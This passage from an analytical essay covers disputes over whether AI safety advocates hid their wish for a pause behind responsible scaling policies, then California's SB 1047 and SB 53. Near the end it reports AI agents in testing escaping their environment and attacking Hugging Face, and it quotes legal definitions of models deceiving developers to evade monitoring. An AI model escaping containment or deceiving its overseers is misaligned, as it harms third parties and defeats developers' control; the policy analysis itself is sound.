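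Ten days before the accusation, *RSPs are pauses done right* (Hubinger, 2023) made the most ambitious case for the policies. Hubinger, who had helped draft Anthropic's RSP, argued that anyone who wants a pause must have some condition in mind for ending it, and might as well ask companies to write that condition into their RSPs. Under his plan, governments would later turn the promises into law. He was glad that people were campaigning for a pause, but he thought that simply calling for one gave governments nothing definite to enact. He thought a complete stop was unrealistic for the time being, and expected the best route to one would still be an RSP with thresholds that were essentially impossible to meet.

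### The accusation

Leahy and Alfour had talked about pauses with researchers, investors and politicians, and said that too many of them reasoned as follows:

1. It would be very good if progress towards AGI stopped, but that is not going to happen.
2. I will therefore argue for something feasible, even though it falls short.
3. If I admit to an extreme belief or back a hopeless policy, people will take me less seriously on the feasible one.
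4. I will therefore be tactical in what I say, without telling outright lies.

Most people in politics would recognise this and see little wrong with it. Leahy and Alfour replied that hiding a belief "in ways that predictably leads people to believe false things" is lying, whatever the speaker intends. On this view, a speaker can lie even if every sentence is true. Suppose an adviser truthfully tells a minister that RSPs would reduce the risk, but does not mention wanting a halt. The minister will probably conclude that the adviser thinks companies can safely keep building with suitable precautions. The adviser could have foreseen this and prevented it with one more sentence.

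They chose RSPs as their newest example because people in the field were, they wrote, "much more vocal about their endorsement of RSPs than their private belief". RSPs also suited the argument because recommending "responsible scaling" seems to accept that companies should be building the models at all, a question left open by asking only that they publish their test results. Leahy and Alfour said they had often been told that they were a minority voice and that there was an acceptable way to continue. ARC Evals had described its proposal as a "pragmatic middle ground" between a moratorium and doing nothing, which made a moratorium sound like one of two foolish extremes.

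They also cited Dario Amodei, who had used Anthropic's RSP to present a moratorium as the most extreme version of an extreme position. This example gives them little support because Amodei, though he may have been wrong, was openly disagreeing with the moratorium. In the apparent source, a 6 October podcast transcribed by a reader of Hubinger's post, he expressed some sympathy for people who found the technology frightening but said that an indefinite or fixed pause "doesn't make much sense to me either".

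In their harshest passage, Leahy and Alfour called the whole practice "lying for personal gain", by which they meant gaining influence. Joe Collman, who agreed with most of what they wrote, thought this part silly. He pointed out that if seeking influence in order to save everybody counts as personal gain, then almost any useful step towards an altruistic goal would count as selfish. Another commenter, Vaniver, defended the phrase, arguing that the influence would serve only its holder's own idea of the good. That is true, but few readers would understand "personal gain" that way.

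### Christiano's reply

Leahy and Alfour wrote that "the loudest silence" was Christiano's, and that others were using his responsible scaling policies (RSPs) to make scaling look safe. They added that anyone who thought a saner world would stop could easily prove them wrong by saying so publicly.

Christiano replied in the comments that he did not think he had ever hidden his views on the dangers of AI or the advantages of slower, more careful development. He often pointed out that catastrophic risk would be lower if the world could coordinate to build AI later and more slowly. He usually added that this looked costly and politically difficult, so he expected it "to require clearer evidence of risk".

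He linked to a fuller statement, *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* (Christiano, 2023), which he had written the week before because several people had asked him for one. In it he wrote that the safest action in an ideal world would be to pause immediately until developers were better prepared. He thought a lasting, global and well-enforced pause that also covered the production of some computing hardware would reduce the risk more than even very good RSPs. But he was unsure about a pause on large training runs in the West alone, because chips would keep improving, which might make progress faster once the pause ended, and some development would move to countries with laxer rules. He thought the current risk was low enough that a company could defend continuing if it had a good plan for detecting and reacting to greater danger. He also wrote that voluntary policies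 were no substitute for regulation, and that a sufficiently competent state would already be regulating.

This almost exactly meets Leahy and Alfour's challenge. It also complicates the idea that Christiano was asking for little, because he estimated that a very good RSP, implemented effectively, might cut the risk tenfold. By that estimate, his demand was proportionate to the danger. However, when a reader called the figure wild, Christiano explained that he was imagining international coordination to regulate AI, and that his main worry was whether anyone would carry the policies out. His estimate therefore applied to a strict, binding system that did not exist, not to the voluntary document that Anthropic had just published. He also accepted that some people would reasonably object to calling private companies "responsible" if they still left a 1% risk of extinction.

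The weak point in Christiano's position is that it depends on waiting for evidence. Collman observed that everyone might die before it became clear that stopping was necessary. Christiano expected strong signs of dangerous capabilities to appear before any catastrophe, and much of the tenfold estimate rests on that expectation. Three years later, he saw a meaningful risk of losing control in the very near term.

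### What the others believed

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who was friendly with many of the people under attack, called the essay "quite misleading and unnecessarily adversarial". He mainly objected that Leahy and Alfour had misdescribed their colleagues' views by combining the claim that in a saner world AGI progress would already have stopped with the claim that otherwise there is "more than a 10% chance we all die". Greenblatt said that many of these people did not hold so simple a view. In numbers he had not considered carefully, he put his own probability of doom at about 35%, but thought that well-implemented RSPs could bring it below 5% if a regulator required them. Someone with those beliefs can recommend RSPs without hiding a belief that only a halt would be enough.

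He also thought "pause" was too vague a word for what would help. Like Christiano, he doubted that stopping large training runs would help much if chips kept improving. He thought a sufficient pause would be closer to asking Nvidia and TSMC, which design and make the chips, to mostly shut down. If he were running the United States, he would slow scaling considerably but focus on safety standards like those in RSPs, because strong international coordination was lacking. Daniel Filan, another commenter, replied that someone running the United States would be in an excellent position to seek that coordination, and could hardly get it without telling anyone that it would be better.

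Greenblatt conceded part of the case. After an exchange with Collman about the phrase "pragmatic middle ground", he agreed ARC Evals should have said its conclusion was not obvious. He thought people and organisations should state their views on the risk clearly, and he found it "sketchy" to avoid saying true things in order to stay respectable and gain power.

Two prominent supporters of RSPs held more or less the belief that Leahy and Alfour had attributed to them. Hubinger commented that if a magic button could stop all AGI progress for fifty years, he "would absolutely press that button". That month Holden Karnofsky (2023) wrote in *We're not ready*, "If it were all up to me, the world would pause now". The pause he wanted would cover chips and algorithms as well as training, and might last for decades. He put the risk of a world run by misaligned AI at between 10% and 90% if developers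 built sufficiently advanced AI soon and on roughly the current course. Karnofsky worked at Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety research, and had been helping to get RSPs adopted. He disclosed that he was married to Anthropic's president.

Karnofsky feared getting a bad version of a pause, so he did not campaign for one. He thought a US law halting larger training runs would probably be good if it had broad public support, even without other countries on board yet. But he thought an executive order would be bad if it was patchily enforced, had no effect on hardware and was likely to be overturned by the next president. In his view, RSPs could attract people who thought the danger remote, and so might establish wide agreement that some conditions would justify a pause. He admitted that his lack of advocacy "could be confused with opposition to outcomes I actually support", which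 is very close to the complaint against him.

### Asking for less, staying silent and deceiving

Leahy and Alfour use the word "lie" for conduct of quite different kinds.

Asking for less than one wants is not dishonest in itself. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of the essay gave the example of someone who wants a minimum wage of $20 an hour but campaigns for $15 because it can pass. The campaigner deceives nobody unless they, at some other point, misrepresent their preference for $20. Hubinger's position is similar. He would have chosen a halt if he could have had one by magic, but he thought that pressing governments for a generic pause would be bad policy. In a separate exchange, he said he would campaign for a six-month pause instead if he thought that would reduce the risk more.

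Silence is harder to judge. Filan pointed out that he does not tell everyone he meets about his weekly iron supplements, so some people have a false belief about his diet. Nobody would call this lying. The philosopher Paul Grice, to whom Filan alludes, held that listeners expect a speaker to volunteer what is relevant to the conversation, so an omission misleads when it leaves out something the listener had reason to expect. By that standard, Filan's silence differs from that of an adviser whom a government consults about the danger of AI. If the adviser recommends audits without mentioning a belief that only a halt would be safe, the government has plainly missed something it wanted to know.

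Eli Tyre had spoken with a number of people in AI policy while evaluating a grant. He thought many of them argued for regulation by citing AI-designed bioweapons, a danger they did believe in, while leaving out other beliefs that sounded too strange. He would not call this a lie unless they also gave a falsely reassuring answer to a direct question.

The commenters offered one possible example. At a US Senate hearing, Senator Gary Peters asked about catastrophic risks from AGI, and Jason Matheny, head of the think tank RAND, replied that he did not know. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, thought this answer poorly described what Matheny believed. Arthur Conmy answered that the senator seemed to be asking how soon AGI would come, and that Matheny had expressed uncertainty about that. Ben Pace checked the recording and found that the question had also covered apocalyptic risks, and that the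 two witnesses before Matheny had played them down. He called the answer "hiding" rather than "lying", and Conmy mostly came to agree. None of them could cite a private estimate from Matheny that contradicted his public answer, and without one, nobody can tell whether he was being evasive or honestly did not know.

As evidence that people state views they do not hold, Leahy and Alfour wrote that many leaders of AI companies say in private that progress should stop, and that safety researchers lie to keep their ties with the companies. They quoted no such conversation and named no one who had said one thing in private and the opposite in public. Their report deserves some weight because they had talked to many of these people, but a reader cannot check it. The essay and the replies do show that people were asking for less than they wanted, and that some had left the larger wish unsaid or hard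 to find.

In his follow-up, *On lies and liars*, Alfour defends using the word "lie" broadly. He defines lying as communicating "anti-information", which predictably makes people more wrong about the world or about what the speaker believes. He accepts that, by this definition, someone can lie by accident, and an honest person can lie consistently by repeating a group's views. This makes the charge easier to prove but much less serious. "Cowardice" and "personal gain" are accusations about motive, and showing that listeners got a false impression does not prove a motive. Eric Neyman, who worked with Christiano, wanted people not to accuse anyone of bad faith without really strong evidence, because nobody can argue usefully with a person whose every word they treat as a calculated move.

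By Alfour's broad definition, a truck used by the accusers' side was arguably a lie too. Neyman described the truck, which a campaign group called Control AI had sent round London's Parliament Square. It carried a slogan against responsible scaling and played a video of Christiano giving a 10–20% chance of an AI takeover and a 50% chance of doom overall. Habryka thought the quotations were accurate, but noted that passers-by might think Christiano agreed with the campaign. The group's website had also been anonymous until that month, when it named a Conjecture employee as its director. The video also counts against the claim that Christiano was silent, because the campaign was using his own public warning against him.

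A misleading silence is usually easy to correct. On 26 October, two days after the accusation, ARC Evals revised its page on RSPs without giving up any of its proposal. METR explains in a footnote that readers had worried the page would seem to offer RSPs as a good substitute for regulation, or conditional pauses as a good substitute for an immediate global pause. The revised page says that voluntary commitments will not be enough, and it no longer includes the phrase "pragmatic middle ground".

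### Does silence keep the window narrow?

Leahy and Alfour also argued that the silence was bad strategy. "If you feel stuck in the Overton window," they wrote, "it is because YOU ARE the Overton window." Each expert who keeps quiet makes a halt look like a fringe idea, and the next expert then finds it harder to speak up.

Suppose ten advisers all privately favour a halt. The first will say so regardless, the second will speak once one colleague has, the third once two have, and so on, until all ten have spoken. If the second adviser were slightly more timid and also waited for two colleagues, nobody after the first would speak, and a minister would take the first for an eccentric even though all ten agree. Very small differences in courage can therefore greatly change which views seem respectable. The example leaves out the minister's own reaction, though, and the minister may not invite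 the advisers back even if all ten speak.

There is some evidence of pressure to keep quiet. The commenter simeon_c recalled that just before the pause letter of March 2023, one of the most senior people in AI governance was saying that writing it was stupid and would make future policy work much harder. Habryka discussed this pressure in *Integrity in AI Governance and Advocacy*, a November 2023 dialogue with a former Conjecture employee who had moved to Washington. By his account, people in governance had for about five years been the loudest in urging others not to discuss extinction in public. Then some people ignored the advice, the open letters appeared, and policy began to move. He guessed that this could have happened at least a year earlier, and perhaps in 2015, when Bill Gates and Elon Musk were already interested.

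He himself offered a rival explanation, that everything depended on ChatGPT and GPT-4 and that officials would have dismissed such people as ridiculous before then. His partner in the dialogue leaned towards this view. She had heard second-hand of at least one congressional office that took someone less seriously after the person brought up extinction. The letters and the new models came out within a few months of each other, so the events of 2023 cannot show how much each contributed.

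She did think that officials were getting a false impression, partly from advisers' tone. An adviser who talks calmly about balancing innovation and safety does not sound like someone who thinks everyone might die, even if they mention the risk. Nate Soares later made a similar complaint in *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*.

The strongest objection to the strategic argument is that by October 2023 the experts were already warning of the danger, though not calling for a halt. The heads of the leading laboratories had signed the extinction statement in May, but none had asked for a halt. A commenter called 307th told Leahy and Alfour that these executives had made their campaign far easier, because the public would have been much harder to persuade if the leading companies had dismissed the idea as science fiction. If 307th is right, a frank warning can widen the range of policies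 the public will consider, even when the person giving it asks for little or nothing.

Hubinger wanted to keep warnings about the danger separate from endorsements of particular policies. He thought scientists had helped the climate cause by saying that the danger was real, and that pressure on them to endorse the most drastic remedies had hurt it. A reader of Christiano's post replied that one can say in the same statement that a halt would solve the problem and that another policy is more likely to work, without demanding a halt. The reader worried that a halt would be much less likely if most influential people never learned that the experts would ideally want one.

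Alfour has since offered evidence of his own in *The Spectre haunting the “AI Safety” Community* (2026). He reports that experts had warned his side about the risks of speaking frankly to politicians. Control AI then briefed more than 150 British lawmakers in little more than a year, and 112 backed its campaign on extinction risk, superintelligence and binding regulation. Alfour concludes that the experts were wrong, and they were, at least about Britain in 2025. But the lawmakers who agreed to a briefing were probably more open to the subject than the rest, and by then they had been reading about AI in the newspapers for two years.

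## The California safety bill of 2024

On 7 February 2024, California state senator Scott Wiener, a Democrat, introduced SB 1047, a bill on the safety of the largest AI models. One of its sponsors was the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, a sister organisation of the group behind the twenty-two-word statement. People who feared extinction helped write the bill, and they had to decide how much to demand in it and how much of their warning to include.

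### What the final text required

The version that both houses passed, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), applied to "covered models", which included any model whose training used more than 10^26 arithmetical operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros) and more than $100 million worth of computing power. Anyone who trained a covered model further became responsible for the result if the extra training used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. From 2027 a state agency could change the numbers of operations, but the dollar amounts would change only with inflation. The most advanced models of June 2024 had used roughly a tenth of the computing power in the main threshold, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *SB 1047* (2024), so Wiener was legislating mainly for future models.

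Before training such a model, a developer had to protect it against theft and misuse, and be able to promptly shut down training and every copy of the model it controlled. The developer also had to write a safety and security protocol detailed enough for an outsider to tell whether it was being followed. The protocol had to set out tests for whether the model posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm" and the conditions for a shutdown. The developer had to publish the protocol, with redactions for things like trade secrets, and show the attorney general the full version on request.

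The bill defined critical harm as mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. The definition also covered mass casualties, or at least $500 million of damage, from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, or from a model that acted with limited human oversight and did something that would be a crime if a person did it. Other harms of comparable gravity also counted.

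The bill's strongest provision barred developers from releasing a covered model, or using it for much beyond training and testing, if there was an unreasonable risk that it would cause or materially enable a critical harm. Developers assessed this risk themselves and didn't need an official's approval in advance, but the state could go to court if it disagreed with their assessment.

From 2026, an independent auditor would check each developer every year, and the developer would publish a redacted version of the audit report. A senior executive would sign a yearly statement of compliance, which would have to assess the risk that following the protocol would not be enough. Developers would have 72 hours to report a safety incident that increased the risk of critical harm, such as the escape of a model's weights or a model acting on its own in ways no user had requested. The bill would protect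 employees who took concerns to the authorities. Companies that rented out large computing clusters would have to identify the customers who could train a covered model on them, and be able to shut those customers' models down.

The attorney general could sue over a violation and ask for damages or a court order. If the violation caused injury or damage, or an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could reach 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, and 30% for a later violation. For a model just over the threshold, that comes to $10 million and $30 million.

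The bill combined the first three rungs of the ladder (disclosure, audits and liability) with a ban on dangerous releases, but it did not require licensing.

### Extinction in the analysis but not in the bill

The bill never uses the word "extinction" or the phrase "loss of control". Its legislative findings warn that AI "not properly subject to human controls" might help to create weapons of mass destruction, which is a danger from people misusing AI. The bill addresses loss of control only through its definitions and duties, such as the clause on models that act with limited human oversight and the shutdown requirement. Readers who already feared superintelligence would recognise the purpose of these provisions, but others would see a bill about weapons and hacking.

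The Assembly committee's analysis still gave legislators the warning of extinction. It opens with a letter in which current and former OpenAI employees warned of "the loss of control of autonomous AI systems potentially resulting in human extinction". The committee called the bill a strong framework for oversight in the face of that danger, and reproduced the main passage of the 2023 pause letter and the full extinction statement. In the same summary, it said that the requirements "are not onerous" and that basic risk assessments were "the bare minimum" Californians should expect.

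Wiener's statement in the analysis mentions guardrails and "hard lessons" from earlier technologies, but not extinction. ASIS International's *California's Legislature Passes Major AI Regulation to Implement Safety, Security Measures* reports that he called the bill a "commonsense measure" to codify commitments that large AI companies had already made. This was close to Hubinger's 2023 plan for turning scaling policies into law. It also raised the awkward question of why, if the danger was extinction, it would be enough to hold companies to promises they had chosen for themselves. The best answer is that a law would not let companies drop those promises when keeping them became expensive.

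### What came out on the way

The April version of the bill was stricter in one respect. It required developers to determine, before training a model, whether they could reasonably rule out that it would have a hazardous capability or come close to having one, allowing for a margin of safety and for later modifications. The final bill does not require this "positive safety determination".

Under the June version, a developer would have needed a certificate of compliance from 2028 before releasing a covered model. A private auditor accredited by a new state body, the Frontier Model Division, would have issued the certificate. This was close to licensing, except that the auditor would have made the decision. By August the bill no longer included the certificate or the division. The June version also required "reasonable assurance" that a developer would not produce an unreasonably dangerous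 model, while the final text requires "reasonable care", which a developer can take and still be wrong. The June version let the attorney general seek the deletion of a model, a remedy the final text does not list.

Some changes strengthened the bill, such as moving the first compulsory audits up from 2028 to 2026. In *Guide to SB 1047*, Zvi Mowshowitz attributes many of the last amendments to Anthropic. He thought many of the changes were strict improvements, but that a few big compromises somewhat weakened the bill's protections to answer objections.

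### The vote and the veto

The state Senate passed an early version of the bill in May by 32 votes to 1. The final version passed the Assembly by 48 to 16 on 28 August and the Senate by 30 to 9 the next day, according to the encyclopedia entry *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. *In Support of SB 1047*, by the computer scientist Aaronson, lists Hinton, Bengio, Russell and Musk among the bill's backers. Astral Codex Ten's *SB 1047 our side of the story*, which draws on anonymous supporters of the bill, reports that Californians favoured it by 62% to 25% in a poll that both sides had worded together.

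OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, while Musk's xAI supported it and Anthropic came to favor it after the amendments. Because three of the biggest companies opposed the bill, it is hard to believe the claim, made by many other opponents, that it was an attempt by the big companies to capture their regulator. Altman had asked the US Senate for licensing, a stricter measure, only fifteen months earlier, so OpenAI's opposition supports Senator Blumenthal's remark about "not those rules".

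Other opponents thought the bill extreme. Dean Ball, a policy writer, conceded in Hyperdimensional's *SB 1047 is Amended* that it was only "a light attack" on the foundations of the digital economy, which he took to be liability waivers for software developers and the freedom to innovate without permission. But he considered even that "a radical step", and he doubted that regulators would stop there. Some supporters hoped regulators would go further. A reader of Aaronson's post wanted the bill to pass "simply so that the next iteration can build upon it". Ball's objection is a moderate form of the suspicion that a small demand is the first step toward a larger one, and a smaller bill would not have answered it.

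Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) agreed with Wiener that California could not "afford to wait for a major catastrophe", but he objected to the bill on two grounds. Rules that covered only the largest and most expensive models might give the public a "false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models could turn out to be just as dangerous. The bill would also apply "stringent standards to even the most basic functions" if a large system performed them. He found the bill both too narrow and too strict, apparently because he thought rules should depend on how people use a system rather than on how much it cost to train.

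Few of the bill's supporters believed Newsom's complaint that it left out smaller models. Mowshowitz's *Newsom vetoes SB 1047* argues that widening the bill would have made a veto more likely, and suggests that the real reasons were fear for the industry, lobbying or Newsom's presidential ambitions. Astral Codex Ten points to the investor Ron Conway, a major donor who had helped Newsom survive a 2021 recall campaign and apparently lobbied against the bill. These are guesses about motive by people who had just lost, but Newsom had earlier worried about a "chilling effect" on the industry, which is hard to reconcile with objecting that the bill covered too few models.

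### "Practically fishy"

Nate Soares published *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* in 2025, while preparing a book on superintelligence with Yudkowsky. It contains the fullest statement of the mismatch charge, which he directed at his friends, some of whom had helped draft SB 1047. He had advised them at the time to be much more explicit that AI threatened extinction and that preventing it required strong, enforceable regulation.

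One of the drafters took the veto as proof that this advice was "dead wrong". The drafter thought the bill had been just slightly too controversial and might have become law if it had been watered down a little more. Soares drew the opposite lesson. He thought politicians had never understood that the bill was about extinction, and that nothing in it gave them reason to. He asked why people who really believed everyone was going to die would ask for annual reports in their bill, and said that would "practically be fishy".

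Soares knew that his friends were sincere, but he argues that strangers will doubt them, so making a small demand is a tactical mistake even for an honest speaker. The suspicion he predicts need not be conscious. A senator may feel that something is off and assume a familiar explanation, such as companies using regulation to shut out competitors.

Soares's summary of the bill is less fair. He writes that it "more-or-less required AI companies to file annual safety reports". The audit, signed statement and protocol review were yearly duties, but he omits the shutdown capability, the 72-hour incident reports, the whistleblower protections and the penalties. Most importantly, he omits the ban on releasing or using a model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties. That clause should matter to Soares, because if a superintelligence would probably kill everyone, as he believes, the bill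 would have made it illegal to release one.

Soares would have a better case about SB 1047's enforcement. Developers would have been the first to judge the risk, and a court could have stopped a release on those grounds only if it shared MIRI's view of superintelligence. The ban did not cover training or testing, although a separate duty of reasonable care covered the whole process. If the first failure is fatal, as MIRI fears, a fine of 10% of the computing costs would come too late. The bill was a much bigger demand than Soares describes, but it still fell far short of what the danger would justify by his own account.

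The bill's wording supports his argument more than its duties do. In the comments he complained that the bill contained, at most, "the faintest of allusions" to the extinction threat. He also objected to safety advocates' milder language about companies helping to "mitigate extreme risks", because it lets a speaker treat the risks as tiny one day and large the next. He wrote that if a car is heading for a cliff, one should shout "STOP" and not propose a talk about gravity risks.

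Soares tells a story to show that officials can handle franker warnings than advocates give them. At a dinner with an elected official in late 2024, he encouraged the other guests to speak their minds. The boldest warning anyone gave was that future AIs might help Iranians make nuclear material. The official replied, "My worries are much bigger than that", and described superintelligence "wiping us completely off the map", perhaps starting in as little as three years. Soares thinks people in the guests' position often mistake their own discomfort at saying something strange for evidence that listeners would react badly.

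The guests at that dinner had clearly misjudged their listener. But the story concerns one unnamed official who was already convinced, and Soares, who collects such anecdotes, cannot share all the details. He also reports that none of the members of Congress who praised his book in private would yet endorse it publicly, so what an official says frankly over dinner is a poor guide to how that official will vote.

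There is some evidence that the bill improved its supporters' reputation for sincerity. Astral Codex Ten says that socialists used to accuse people worried about extinction of promoting the technology on the companies' behalf, but were surprisingly fair to them during the fight over SB 1047. It suggests this was because the bill's supporters were opposing Silicon Valley billionaires. Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety had also given away about $20 million of shares in an AI company after critics alleged a conflict of interest, which is evidence of his sincerity. However, the one socialist editor the post quotes on changing his mind, Nathan Robinson of Current Affairs, credits his own use of AI tools rather than the backers' actions.

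### What Cruz and Vance objected to

Soares quotes two Republicans as evidence that the message had failed. Senator Ted Cruz warned that regulation would leave the country "behind China in the race to lead AI innovation". J.D. Vance said regulations would "entrench the tech incumbents that we actually have" and make it harder for new companies to compete. Soares thought both men sounded as if they were discussing an ordinary young industry.

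Neither quotation mentions SB 1047, and Cruz and Vance both said similar things about AI rules in general. After the classified AI briefing for senators in July 2023, about seven months before Wiener introduced his bill, Cruz told Fox News that Democrats' "stringent regulations" could let China take the lead. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Congress Should Not Allow a Big Govt-Big Tech Takeover of AI* records him making the same case against regulation in Congress. In Paris in February 2025, Vance told an international summit that restricting AI would "unfairly benefit incumbents". SB 1047 may have hardened these opinions, as Soares suspects, but Cruz already held his before the bill was introduced.

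Cruz and Vance had also heard the larger warning. In June 2025, The Texas Tribune's *Ted Cruz wants to stop states from regulating AI* (2025) reported that opponents of Cruz's effort planned an advertising campaign to remind conservatives that their own politicians, including Cruz, had voiced alarm about superhuman AI "going rogue." In a footnote, Soares describes an interview with Vance shortly after Vance had read AI 2027, a scenario in which AI kills almost everyone. Asked whether the US government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control, Vance said he did not know, because China might not pause too.

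Soares thought this was a good sign because Vance was at last engaging with the real problem. Some of Soares's friends thought it was a bad sign because Vance seemed set on the race. Both readings are reasonable, but neither supports the claim that a franker bill would have changed Vance's position, since he had read about extinction in plain language and still worried about China.

Neither Cruz nor Vance made the inference that Soares attributes to their audience, and nobody he quotes said that the bill's backers would have asked for more if they had meant it. Some opponents understood the motive and disliked it. Mowshowitz describes people who hoped that a focus on "scientifically proven" harms would let them ignore existential risk, and who celebrated the safety advocates' disappointment. *Take JD Vance's AI speech literally*, a commentary on the Paris speech from From the New World, sides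 with Vance and complains that the AI safety movement had heavily influenced the Biden administration's policy. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) concluded that the two sides in California broadly shared the goals of innovation and safety but disagreed about how likely and how imminent the harms were. Such opponents needed an argument about the danger, which stronger clauses in the bill would not have supplied, though a franker preamble might at least have started the discussion.

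### The replies under the essay

Commenters on Soares's essay disagreed about what a stronger bill would have achieved. One argued that a stricter SB 1047 would have been less likely to pass, because opponents would have found it easier to attack and fewer people would have seen it as a step in the right direction. The commenter could not see who would have switched from opposing the bill to supporting it: "surely not the AI companies and VCs" who had lobbied against it.

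Soares answered that he had wanted a bill whose stated purpose was to address "a looming danger described by a variety of scientists and industry leaders", with provisions to match, rather than the same bill with a few more restrictions. He had no strong view on whether that bill would have been more likely to pass. He remembered telling the drafters that his version would be less likely to pass but would do more good for the public conversation, and would matter much more if it became law. He added that hindsight bias might have shaped this memory.

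This is a large concession because it accepts the critics' main point about votes. Soares tried to limit it by pointing out that Newsom had vetoed the real bill, so a different one might have had a better chance. But the same argument applies to any alternative bill, including the weaker one that the drafter wished for.

The commenter also argued that the bill itself would have helped reduce the risk of an AI takeover, although it fell well short of everything one would want. Soares thought the bill's effect on the conversation had been between neutral and quite bad. In his view, it had perhaps set Cruz and Vance against regulation, and had led prominent Democrats such as Newsom and Nancy Pelosi to oppose doing much. More insidiously, he suspected, people had learned from it that they would not be taken seriously if they mentioned extinction, and that yearly safety reports would more or less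 deal with the problem.

Marcus shared the last of Soares's worries. In *Why California's AI safety bill should (still) be signed into law*, he feared that legislators who passed the bill would say "Great, AI has been taken care of". Newsom's warning of a "false sense of security" was similar, though his concern was with smaller models. Marcus still supported the bill "even in weakened form", and said in the same article that it would not be nearly enough. His example suggests that a speaker can endorse a modest measure and make clear in about one sentence that it is not sufficient.

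One commenter in the thread thought that having no bill would have been better than having a weak one. The commenter agreed that an extinction bill would not have been politically feasible, so by this standard nobody would have introduced a bill. Another wrote that sensible politicians care little about a bill's stated purpose and will judge it by its likely effects, because they have seen many laws do things nobody intended. If that is right, Soares expected too much from a preamble, and the drafters were right to care most about the clauses.

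A commenter who put the risk at about 25% also had a reason not to simply demand a halt. A movement to stop AI might make things much worse in many of the cases where disaster was not otherwise coming, so the commenter could not honestly say "this is ridiculous and should stop" without specifying what kind of stop. The comparison was with Iranian leftists who confidently argued that the Shah's regime should end and did not expect what replaced it. Someone whose estimate is closer to MIRI's 90% has much less to lose from a badly designed halt.

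Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, agreed with Soares that a speaker should not seem ashamed of a belief. But he thought it was a mistake to treat a belief as obvious when talking to people who do not share it, because they may feel they have no room to object. He recommended stating the concern plainly while acknowledging which parts a listener might doubt. Soares largely accepted this, and explained that by "courage" he meant naming the real problem, which a speaker can do politely.

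### One veto and two theories

Soares admits that the veto could not settle the argument with his friend, because each of them had expected something like it. A cautious governor would reject the bill if it was slightly too controversial, or if it was too modest to convince anybody of an emergency. If rich donors had persuaded him, both explanations might be wrong.

The votes in the legislature are better evidence than the veto, since 120 members could take a position, compared with one governor. In each house, three-quarters of the members who voted supported a bill that imposed real duties and whose committee analysis explicitly warned of extinction. Overriding a veto in California takes two-thirds of each house, or 27 senators and 54 Assembly members. The bill had enough votes in the Senate and was six short in the Assembly, which is consistent with the drafter's view that it had only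 just missed. The fate of its successor, SB 53, is also consistent with that view, since Newsom signed it in 2025 after its audit requirement was removed. Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* describes that cut.

Both facts concern the chance of passing a modest bill. Nobody introduced the stronger bill that Soares wanted, so any estimate of its chances is a guess. They were probably poor, because the companies that fought SB 1047 would have had more reason to fight a stronger bill, and Soares more or less agreed. The veto is not evidence against his claim that such a bill would have improved the conversation even in defeat, but he has no comparable case to support it. Soares and the drafter could both be right, since the drafter was trying to predict what Newsom would sign and Soares was trying to predict what people would learn from the attempt.

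The drafter told Soares that early endorsements of his book were "slightly breaking" their picture of where the Overton window was. But they were still not sure that SB 1047 should have been bolder. They pointed out that the endorsements showed frankness was working in 2025, while the drafters had chosen their words in 2023.

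## The disclosure laws of 2025 and 2026

Governor Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047, a larger bill by the same senator. SB 53 was the first law of its kind in the United States, and New York and Illinois followed with similar ones. Anthropic supported all three. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has written that a very capable AI might go wrong in ways that "could involve exterminating humanity". The laws he wanted first mostly require companies to publish documents, and he has explained why he thought regulation should start there.

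### What SB 53 requires

SB 53 applies to anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 operations, the same threshold as in SB 1047. Most of SB 53's duties apply only to developers that also had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. According to the text in AGORA's database of AI laws, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), such a developer must publish a "frontier AI framework" that explains how it decides that a model could be catastrophically dangerous, what safeguards it then applies, whether it uses outside assessors, how it protects unreleased weights from theft, and how it manages the risks of using its models internally. The developer must follow this framework. With each new frontier model, it must also publish a summary of its risk assessments and their results. It must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of the risks from internal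 use every three months, unless it sets another reasonable schedule.

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading the control of its developer or user. Wiener's SB 53 is weaker than his SB 1047, but its language is slightly franker. Its findings name "loss of control" as a danger, a phrase that SB 1047 never used, though neither bill mentions extinction.

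Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days of discovering it. If it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell a suitable authority. The law recognises four kinds of incident:

1. Somebody steals or tampers with a model's weights, and this leads to death or injury.
2. A catastrophic risk comes about and causes harm.
3. A developer loses control of a model, and this leads to death or injury.
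4. A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

Except in the fourth case, the duty begins only after the harm has happened. This mattered in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the state considered the attack below the threshold for reporting, though OpenAI disclosed it anyway. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes within days, and that none of these triggered the law either.

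The largest fine is $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue for it. A fine of that size is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that takes in $500 million a year, and a much smaller share for the leading laboratories.

Developers remain free to train and release any model they like. No official approves a framework in advance, and SB 53 gives the state no power to block a model. A company chooses its own danger thresholds and safeguards and can relax them later, provided it publishes the revised framework and a justification within 30 days. The law does forbid a company from quietly breaking a promise it has published.

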